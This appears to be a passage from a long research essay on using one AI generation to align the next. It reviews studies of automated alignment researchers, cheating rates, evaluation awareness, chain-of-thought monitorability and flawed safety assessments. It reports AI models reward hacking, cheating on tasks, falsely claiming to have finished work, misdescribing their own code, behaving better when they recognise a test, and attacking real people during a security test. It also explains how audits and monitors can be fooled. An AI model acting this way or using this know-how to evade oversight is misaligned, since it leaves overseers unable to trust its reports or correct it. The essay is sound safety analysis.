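*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. People who supervise agents have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If a developer then trains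 the next model on these hasty approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that tired people accept.

This position paper draws on other people's research, and much of its evidence comes from self-reports, programming and older forms of automation. It gives no estimate of how quickly alignment researchers would lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan that the person has to keep track of. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

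Several of their remedies would help a developer keep the option of returning to human work. Staff can regularly do their tasks without AI, and reviewers can write down their own view before they see the agent's. Managers can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. The last may be the most useful to a developer, because a falling catch rate would be a measurable sign that it is losing its ability to stop.

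How hard it is to go back to working without N depends on how much skill people have kept and whether they can trust the work N has already done. In the earlier example, aligning N+1 needs 24 months of work at a human pace, and N makes the work four times faster. Suppose the developer withdraws N after three months, when the work is half finished.

| Situation | Further months needed |
|---|---|
| N continues after all | 3 |
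| People take over with their skills intact | 12 |
| People take over, but work at half speed for the first year | 18 |
| As above, and they must also redo N's work | 30 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might hesitate to withdraw a system it has doubts about, and how much time it might give up to stay prepared. If staff worked without AI one day in five, the original project would take about seven months instead of six.

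A developer could also fall back on the previous generation, as Fable 5's users did. This would be faster than using people alone. But if N turned out to be scheming, the developer would have to ask why N's predecessor, which helped check N, had missed the scheming.

### Gradual adoption when harm may be permanent

One response to steps that are hard to reverse is to take them gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman show when this is best for society. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident people become that the technology is safe.

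When the possible damage outweighs the technology's benefits, a sector should adopt it only if

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then arise, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. In this model, the case for adopting slowly therefore depends entirely on irreversibility.

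In their main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors would be stuck. The least dangerous sectors adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

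Adoption is slow partly because people learn little from uneventful years. With these numbers, one year without a disaster lowers its probability only from 20% to 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. A developer that just waited a few months between generations would learn almost nothing at this rate, so it would need research that produced evidence much faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might increase the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely, and that the right values for their model are very uncertain. Their reasoning also works better for misuse than for scheming. A scheming AI might behave well until people could no longer switch back, so years without trouble would be weak evidence that it was safe.

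One lesson from the model does apply to a single developer. The developer can assign tasks to generation N in order of how badly and how permanently they could go wrong, starting with research that people can easily check or repeat. Firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly when left to themselves, because they bear only part of the damage.

### How waiting closes options

Waiting can also remove choices. Gans reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's main assumption and supposes that people learn about harm only by using the technology. In this two-period model, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

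Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and damage of 4 if the technology turns out to be harmful, which has a 27% chance. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society can't learn anything about the harm, it should reject the technology, because the expected damage of 1.08 is larger than the benefit. If society can learn from using the technology and can reverse its decision, it should adopt the technology fully at once, accepting a small expected loss to find out whether it is safe. If society can learn but not reverse, then in Gans's model it should still adopt the technology, but only at about 45% of full use in the first period.

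A developer can give only some people access to a model by hosting it and limiting who uses it, but not by releasing the weights, because one person with a copy can pass it on to everybody else.

The June case gives some support to Gans's assumption. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government had a report of a new bypass within three days. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but a serious one could have come to light the same way. Wider use is less likely to expose scheming, since a scheming AI would try to behave well in front of its users.

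Rivals are another reason why waiting has a downside. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead and waits four months before using N. If it later sees a warning sign in N+1, it can pause for only two months before a rival catches up. By waiting early, it has used up time that might have been more valuable later, when it knew more about the danger. Once a rival has overtaken it, stopping its own work no longer prevents the more dangerous system from being built.

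Computing power may also accumulate during a pause. If a developer triples its supply of chips in a year, it might normally spread the increase over two generations of models, each using about 1.7 times as much computing power as the last. After a year's pause, it could make the whole threefold jump in one generation, which would undermine a plan that depends on each generation being only a little more capable than the one before. The developer could avoid this by using only some of the chips for its next model, or by using them for safety research during the pause. Either would take discipline, which rivals with the same chips might lack.

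How much a developer loses by refusing a step depends on the step. If it refuses to train or test N, it loses evidence it may be unable to get any other way. It loses much less by refusing to release N's weights, because users and outside researchers can find many of the same problems through a hosted service, which the developer can still withdraw if they do.

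## How well can one generation align the next today?

A developer that refuses to build generation N also gives up N's help in aligning N+1, and how much it loses depends on how good that help is. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving AI systems an alignment problem, some computing power and a way to score their results. Staff and research fellows at Anthropic ran two of the tests that come closest to measuring it in 2026. The AI systems did well in both, but only on problems that people had already found a way to score.

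### Weak teachers and strong students

The earlier study used weak-to-strong training, an experiment that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 as a stand-in for supervising a system more capable than oneself. A small model, representing people, labels a set of examples. A larger model, representing the AI they will have to supervise, learns from those labels, mistakes included. Researchers hope the larger model will end up better than the small one.

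Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student's best score is 80%. A student that scores 75% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of doing this. The student, which had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Its teacher had 0.5 billion. Each copy ran its own experiments and shared its findings and code with the others. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI researchers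 reached 0.97 in five days, with a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the AI researchers could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and adjust to the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports weaker results on other tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

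Wen and colleagues then took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, which could have been chance. This was a weak test, because they tried only one method and suspect that their technique for drawing out Sonnet 4's own judgements was too crude. Still, it gave no sign that success on small models would carry over to a commercial one.

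### Ten known failures

In August 2026 a second team moved from a stand-in to alignment itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests, or benchmarks, already measure. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model that had the problem. Each copy repeated the same cycle:

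1. It read a survey of earlier research, which other AI systems had prepared, and the results of the other four copies.
2. It wrote a short paper describing a training method, before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring AI checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and added it to a shared leaderboard.

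A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the model's original result and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined their scores using a geometric mean to penalise uneven progress. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43% overall, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

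| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by best AI method | Hours to beat best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | Almost 0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
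| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acts covertly to gain an advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No human ideas |
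| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The team held back one more benchmark for each failure and never told the AI researchers which one. The top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response. The chosen methods improved almost all of these scores too and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

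This success depended on having several benchmarks for each failure. When a team of AI researchers worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2% on a second and widened the gap by 12% on a third. A developer that discovers a new failure and has only one test for it could easily end up with a fix that works only on that test.

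Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better-behaved model. The untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for deception on Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. The team audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it couldn't tell whether progress had stopped or slowed.

The fixes also made the models worse at some other tasks. The team rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of around 11 points could be attributed to chance. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method for reward hacking, which has the best score in the table, lowered its model's maths score by 10 points. The first version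 of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the methods as "preserving general capability". The later version says "largely preserving", and its title limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen's team then carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the AI methods.

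The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the best AI method closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed 68%. The average human idea closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

The team does not treat this as a direct comparison between people and AI, because the people never got to test and improve their ideas. For example, the only human idea on power seeking failed the capability check, but its author might have fixed that on a second attempt. The AI result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have come up with stronger ideas.

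Cost may be a more useful comparison. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour each to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. The team paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an idea that took the full eight hours. A developer can get well over a hundred tested ideas from the AI researchers for less than the price of one untested idea from a person.

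The AI researchers did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs that didn't. The team suggests that current AI may not need experienced researchers to guide it on such tasks. But all the runs drew on the same survey of published human research, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. The experiment shows only that the AI didn't need an extra human suggestion when it already had human research to draw on.

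Giving the AI researchers direction made more difference in the earlier study. When Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, the group progressed faster and reached a higher score. Without these starting points, the AI researchers quickly settled on similar ideas.

People also seem to matter more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people directing AI research agents to create new benchmarks and found that the people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. By contrast, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 runs in which AI agents trained other models towards a given score. The agents reliably carried out the work and improved the models, and execution was not the main constraint on their results. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment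 work*, treats benchmark design as conceptual research and thinks AI could automate the rest of experimental work without automating that part. For now, a developer could hand over much of the search for fixes to AI but would still need people to design the tests.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

In most of these experiments, a strong model fixed much weaker ones, but alignment bootstrapping needs a weaker model to fix a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the checkpoint scores 158.

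The checkpoint had already been trained on some alignment-related examples, but it hadn't had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten failures at once, because fixing one can make another worse. It could write and select training data but not invent new training methods. The team used Petri to score each attempt. An attempt didn't count if it made any of the failures significantly worse, or if it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to recognise that it was being tested.

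In a similar experiment, twelve copies of Opus 4.8 spent a week working on an open model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 on the team's combined scale, but it broke the rule about refusals, because the model had become safer partly by turning down requests it should have accepted. The best attempt that followed all the rules got 22.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect one. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. On this audit, Sonnet 5 therefore achieved about 90% of the improvement that Anthropic's full process achieved.

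Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which it made from simple templates and public datasets. Training for two open models, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons between answers. Anthropic describes the result as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. This overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, because Anthropic's procedure has to shape the model's behaviour in general, while Sonnet 5 had to improve only what the audit measured.

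This is the best evidence so far that one generation can do useful work on aligning the next, but it is far from a full test of the plan.

The two models' capabilities were only two points apart on the index. The plan calls for small steps, but the experiment can't show how quickly the method would get worse with larger steps, or whether it would work many times in a row.

**People already knew what to look for.** They chose the ten failures and supplied the audit. In the loop that Bowkis and colleagues describe, generation N also helps find out what might be wrong with N+1 and write the safety assessment. Sonnet 5 did neither, so we can infer little from its success about research whose results are hard to check.

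Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Developers often continue training models this way. If the improvements were lost, a developer would have to repeat the alignment work and the audit after that training.

**Sonnet 5's best result was selected and scored with the same audit.** In the experiments on small models, Petri was an independent check because the AI researchers were working towards other benchmarks. Sonnet 5 worted towards the Petri score directly, and its 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, so some of it may come from luck or overfitting to Petri.

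The audit also measures only behaviour, which a scheming model could fake. The rule against becoming more aware of tests helps only if the model shows that awareness. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that automated audits are practical but that it is unclear whether they matter for existential safety. They think tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool are much more important, but very hard to build. A score of 65% therefore can't replace an estimate of how likely N+1 is to be scheming.

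They are more hopeful that work on today's models will still be useful later. They think current models are probably similar to the future ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. If they are right, results like Sonnet 5's could help with the next few generations, even if those results provide little evidence about superintelligence.

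Most of the direct evidence here comes from Anthropic studying its own models. Shah and Farquhar say their team also works on how weak overseers can train strong systems, but it has yet to publish most of its recent experiments. In a related experiment outside Anthropic, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (*SIGMA*, 2026) had a model improve its own alignment using a written description of how it should behave. The model invented moral dilemmas, trained on them and graded its own answers. Its score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI agents fell from 22.6 to 14.8, and on another, called Agentic Misalignment, from 79.1 to 3.8.

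Those are large improvements, especially since the model had trained only on single chat exchanges and the benchmarks involved longer tasks. If the method works on more capable systems, N+1 could do some of its own alignment training. But the developer would then be relying on N+1's judgement before establishing that N+1 was trustworthy.

### How often the AI researchers cheated

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 attempts on the ten failures. Claude confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the team reported. At a rate of 2.4%, a group of AI researchers that made 150 attempts would cheat three or four times.

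The true number may be higher, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. The monitor was also the same model as the researchers, so they could share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. Wen and colleagues did not predict how the AI in their study would cheat, and when they tried to block its methods, it found new ones.

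Some evidence is more encouraging. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a series of agents that repeatedly rewrote the software around their underlying model. The experimenters selected agents only by their scores, yet later agents reward-hacked less on a separate set of programming tasks. The experiment doesn't show which changes were responsible, and rewriting an agent's software is different from training a new model.

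A rate of 2.4% is low enough for current systems to be useful to developers when people can check the final result on a test the AI has never seen. The same rate would be much more worrying if the AI also wrote the safety assessment, because a single undetected case there could matter more than all the honest work.

### Why alignment may improve more slowly than capability

Chen and colleagues expect AI to keep making progress on alignment but warn that capability may improve faster because feedback on it is easier to get. In their main experiments, an AI researcher could train a model in half an hour and score it soon afterwards. More serious failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, five AI researchers making 30 attempts each would need 90 days to do the work that took about two days in this study.

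Rare failures make alignment even harder to test. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 long tasks, a developer would need to watch about 3,000 such tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 3,000 more to check whether a fix had worked. A developer trying to make the model better at those tasks, by contrast, could learn something from every one.

Some failures have no benchmark, perhaps because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. AI researchers then have no score to improve, however many of them there are. Benchmarks also stop being useful as models become more capable, so people have to keep replacing them.

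Extra research time can also stop helping when the tests stay the same. In another week-long experiment, on an open model with 72 billion parameters, the AI researchers found their best acceptable solution 80 hours before the end and didn't improve on it in 112 more attempts.

Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments are worth running, so that researchers can run slow experiments only for the most promising ideas. They also propose a system that would forecast the failures of generation N+1 from what developers know at generation N, using earlier generations as practice. These forecasts might help developers write the right tests in time, but they would probably be least reliable if N+1 failed in a way no earlier model had.

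## How could an AI wrongly certify that its successor is safe?

A score like Claude Sonnet 5's 65% can't replace a safety assessment. As AI takes over more of the research, generation N will write more of that assessment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if N were honestly trying to help.

### What goes into a safety assessment

Nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very capable system. The obvious experiment, giving N+1 the chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it does, is too dangerous. Researchers therefore study proxies. They run honesty tests, experiment on deliberately misaligned models, and look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings.

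Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and the model's ability to keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. None of these yields a probability of scheming by itself, so somebody has to judge how much each result matters and combine them.

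Bowkis and colleagues call these judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem. People may still do a fuzzy task well, as when they decide whether a photograph shows a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Asking more people then helps little, because they tend to make the same mistake.

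Whole scientific fields have made such mistakes. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite having no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. It could fail altogether in alignment, because a developer may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned system.

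### Why the errors that survive are hard to see

Reviewers remove the errors they can recognise. Suppose N's research contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 95% of the 80 ordinary ones but only 5% of the 20 that are hard to recognise. They would find 77 errors, leaving 4 ordinary ones and 19 hard ones. Similar people doing a second review would find only about 5 more, including about one of the hard ones. The research would then seem nearly free of mistakes, although about 18 hard errors would remain.

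Training can have the same effect before anyone reviews the work. If people reward research that looks correct to them, the AI learns to avoid only the mistakes they notice.

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they could be worse in research done by AI:

- Training pushes an AI towards human approval harder than a career in science pushes a person.
- An AI may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
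- Copies of one AI share their weights and training data, so they are more likely than separate human teams to be wrong together.
- AI can produce far more research than people can check carefully, and the connections between the studies are harder to trace.
- The methods needed for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

They also warn about the point when AI systems begin to design the measures of alignment as well as improve on them. A flaw in a measure would then affect every study that used it.

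As evidence that current models make such errors, Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but developers caught these cases, so the figures don't establish that people miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two and conclude only that AI research could contain more errors after review.

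A plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer, as a small example from November 2026 shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would take forbidden shortcuts. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice believed Fable's account of its work, suspected a bug in the grader, and nearly overruled it. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that Fable had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

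Automated checks can also miss a problem when they leave out the records that contain it. In July 2026 Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no more cases as serious. The wider search makes another omission less likely, but it still relied on Claude to review the behaviour of Claude models.

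### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose N writes ten papers about N+1, and all ten favour the view that it is safe. Each paper had a 0.9 probability of favouring that view if N+1 is safe and a 0.3 probability if it isn't. Before reading them, the developer thought N+1 was equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

A favourable paper is three times as likely if N+1 is safe. If the papers are independent, the developer can multiply these ratios:

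odds that N+1 is safe = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

This leaves a 1 in 59,050 chance that N+1 is unsafe.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues mention the "persona selection model", a theory that training mainly selects among characters a model has already learned to imitate. If the assumption is false, the papers can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, and each has a 0.9 probability of being favourable either way. The calculation becomes:

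P(ten favourable papers if safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten favourable papers if unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

P(unsafe after ten favourable papers) = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.349) ≈ 1 in 11

The risk is more than 5,000 times as high as first calculated. If a false assumption made favourable results certain, the risk would rise to about 1 in 5.

| Favourable papers | Chance that N+1 is unsafe, if papers are independent | Chance that N+1 is unsafe, if they share the assumption |
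|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 10.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,050 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 11 |

After about five papers that rely on the assumption, more of them add almost nothing. One favourable paper that didn't rely on it would reduce the risk to 1 in 31. Research showing that the assumption had only a 1% chance of being false would reduce the risk to about 1 in 101. A developer could therefore learn more from one study of the assumption than from 90 more papers that rely on it.

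The difference could change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, success was worth 100, and one version valued catastrophe at −1,000. With those values, continuing is worth almost 100 if the developer treats the papers as independent, but about zero if it allows for the shared assumption.

This is an easy case, because the developer knows about the assumption and can quantify it. Some connections between real studies will be unknown, and new ones can appear suddenly. If N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which conclusions depend on which premises. These would help with assumptions somebody has noticed, but the most dangerous assumptions may be those that N and its reviewers all take for granted.

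### Models that suspect a test

The example also assumes that an unsafe system usually fails tests, but such a system may pass if it can tell when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. This awareness includes recognising tests.

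Suppose, as a worst case, that an unsafe system recognised 95% of tests and behaved exactly as a safe system would in those tests. Its chance of a favourable result would rise from 0.3 to 0.87, nearly the same as a safe system's 0.9. Ten favourable papers would then reduce the chance that N+1 was unsafe only from 50% to 42%, even if the papers shared no assumption.

Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

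However, a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Stating only that the model was in a test made no significant difference. Stating the test's purpose improved the results substantially, and stating a wrong purpose worsened them substantially.

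These tests made the models look less safe than they were in use, while people usually fear the opposite. But the result isn't very reassuring about scheming, because if models do better when they know what a test measures, a scheming model that guessed this correctly could use it to pass.

Newer models may also react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. peralice added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a developer whose tests were as easy to recognise would underestimate cheating about fivefold.

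According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 found that 43% of audit transcripts had signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other results for this effect.

A model can also behave harmfully while suspecting a test. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.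 They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

### Better training and better oversight

One reply is that AI could learn good judgement from tasks people can check. For example, a developer might train N to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that N would become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, N will learn to predict their flawed results. The developer also can't easily find out whether the skill has carried over, because that would require judging the new tests N designs.

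AI companies sometimes point out that models trained on checkable tasks have also become good at fuzzy ones, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so training could improve it directly. They suggest testing N on research problems that people solved after N's training cutoff, so that researchers would know the right answers. Good results would be real evidence that N has sound research judgement, but weaker evidence about its judgement on questions without precedent in earlier research. Researchers can't yet reliably predict how training carries over to new tasks, so this doesn't fully answer the argument.

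Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, ideally after checking only the one point on which the dispute depends. Debate and iterated amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones, could catch errors in individual studies, including some that reviewers would otherwise miss.

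They help less with the ten papers. For instance, somebody still has to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to N+1, and experts may disagree. The parts of a safety assessment are also uncertain and connected, while existing methods mostly assume that people can combine the answers in a straightforward way. A debate could expose a shared assumption if one of the AI systems attacked it, but two copies of the same model might both overlook it.

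Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing the evidence. An AI would study a large collection of research and produce a few new studies that captured what it had learned. A second AI would try to predict the collection's conclusions from those studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People could then examine a few studies closely instead of skimming thousands.

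This would be safer than asking N to pick the most important papers, because the developer would have a measure of how much the selection leaves out. It still wouldn't remove an assumption that the papers share. If all ten papers in the example depended on one, three new studies that predicted their conclusions perfectly might well depend on it too, and they would score well for agreeing with the papers even where the papers were wrong. The main benefit would be giving people time to look for the assumption.

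### Could developers detect dangerous misalignment anyway?

The plan from Anthropic's Sam Bowman depends less on getting the theory right. Bowman expects that if an AI at about the level of human experts were misaligned enough to cause permanent harm, some known technique could reveal it in time. He thinks about half a dozen different checks, each built to a high standard, should be enough. To escape them all, a model would have to hide its intentions from anyone examining its written reasoning or its internal workings, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many staged ones, all while people regularly checked its work.

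In 2025, Bowman said there were essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is useful evidence about the models of the time, but it is weaker than it sounds, because people would be unlikely to know about a failure that no test could detect.

Two of the obstacles Bowman describes have since become smaller, because models are better at recognising tests and their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Both findings rely on indirect measures, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models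 will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise report that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Anthropic used tools for reading a model's internal workings to find signs of test awareness, which a model may not put into words. This finding supports Bowman's case. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internal workings too. Without it, they may soon be unable to verify developers' safety claims about loss of control.

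Bowman's plan also relies on retraining a model that fails and testing it again, so a developer may get a pass only after many attempts. Suppose the checks pass every aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a developer would need about two attempts on average to get a pass, and about 5% of the models that pass would be misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, a pass would take about ten attempts on average, and about 49% of the models that pass would be misaligned. A developer should therefore trust a pass much less when it follows a long series of failures, even if the checks haven't become less accurate.

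Bowman suggests testing the checks by having experts who know exactly how they work try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If the experts succeed, the checks aren't good enough. If they fail, the developer has only limited reassurance, because a real misaligned model might be different from the ones the experts built. For systems at about human level, this is a strong reply to the argument, as long as the checks really are independent. It is weaker for later generations, which might find ways round the checks that no human expert would think of.

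### Do safety methods fail together?

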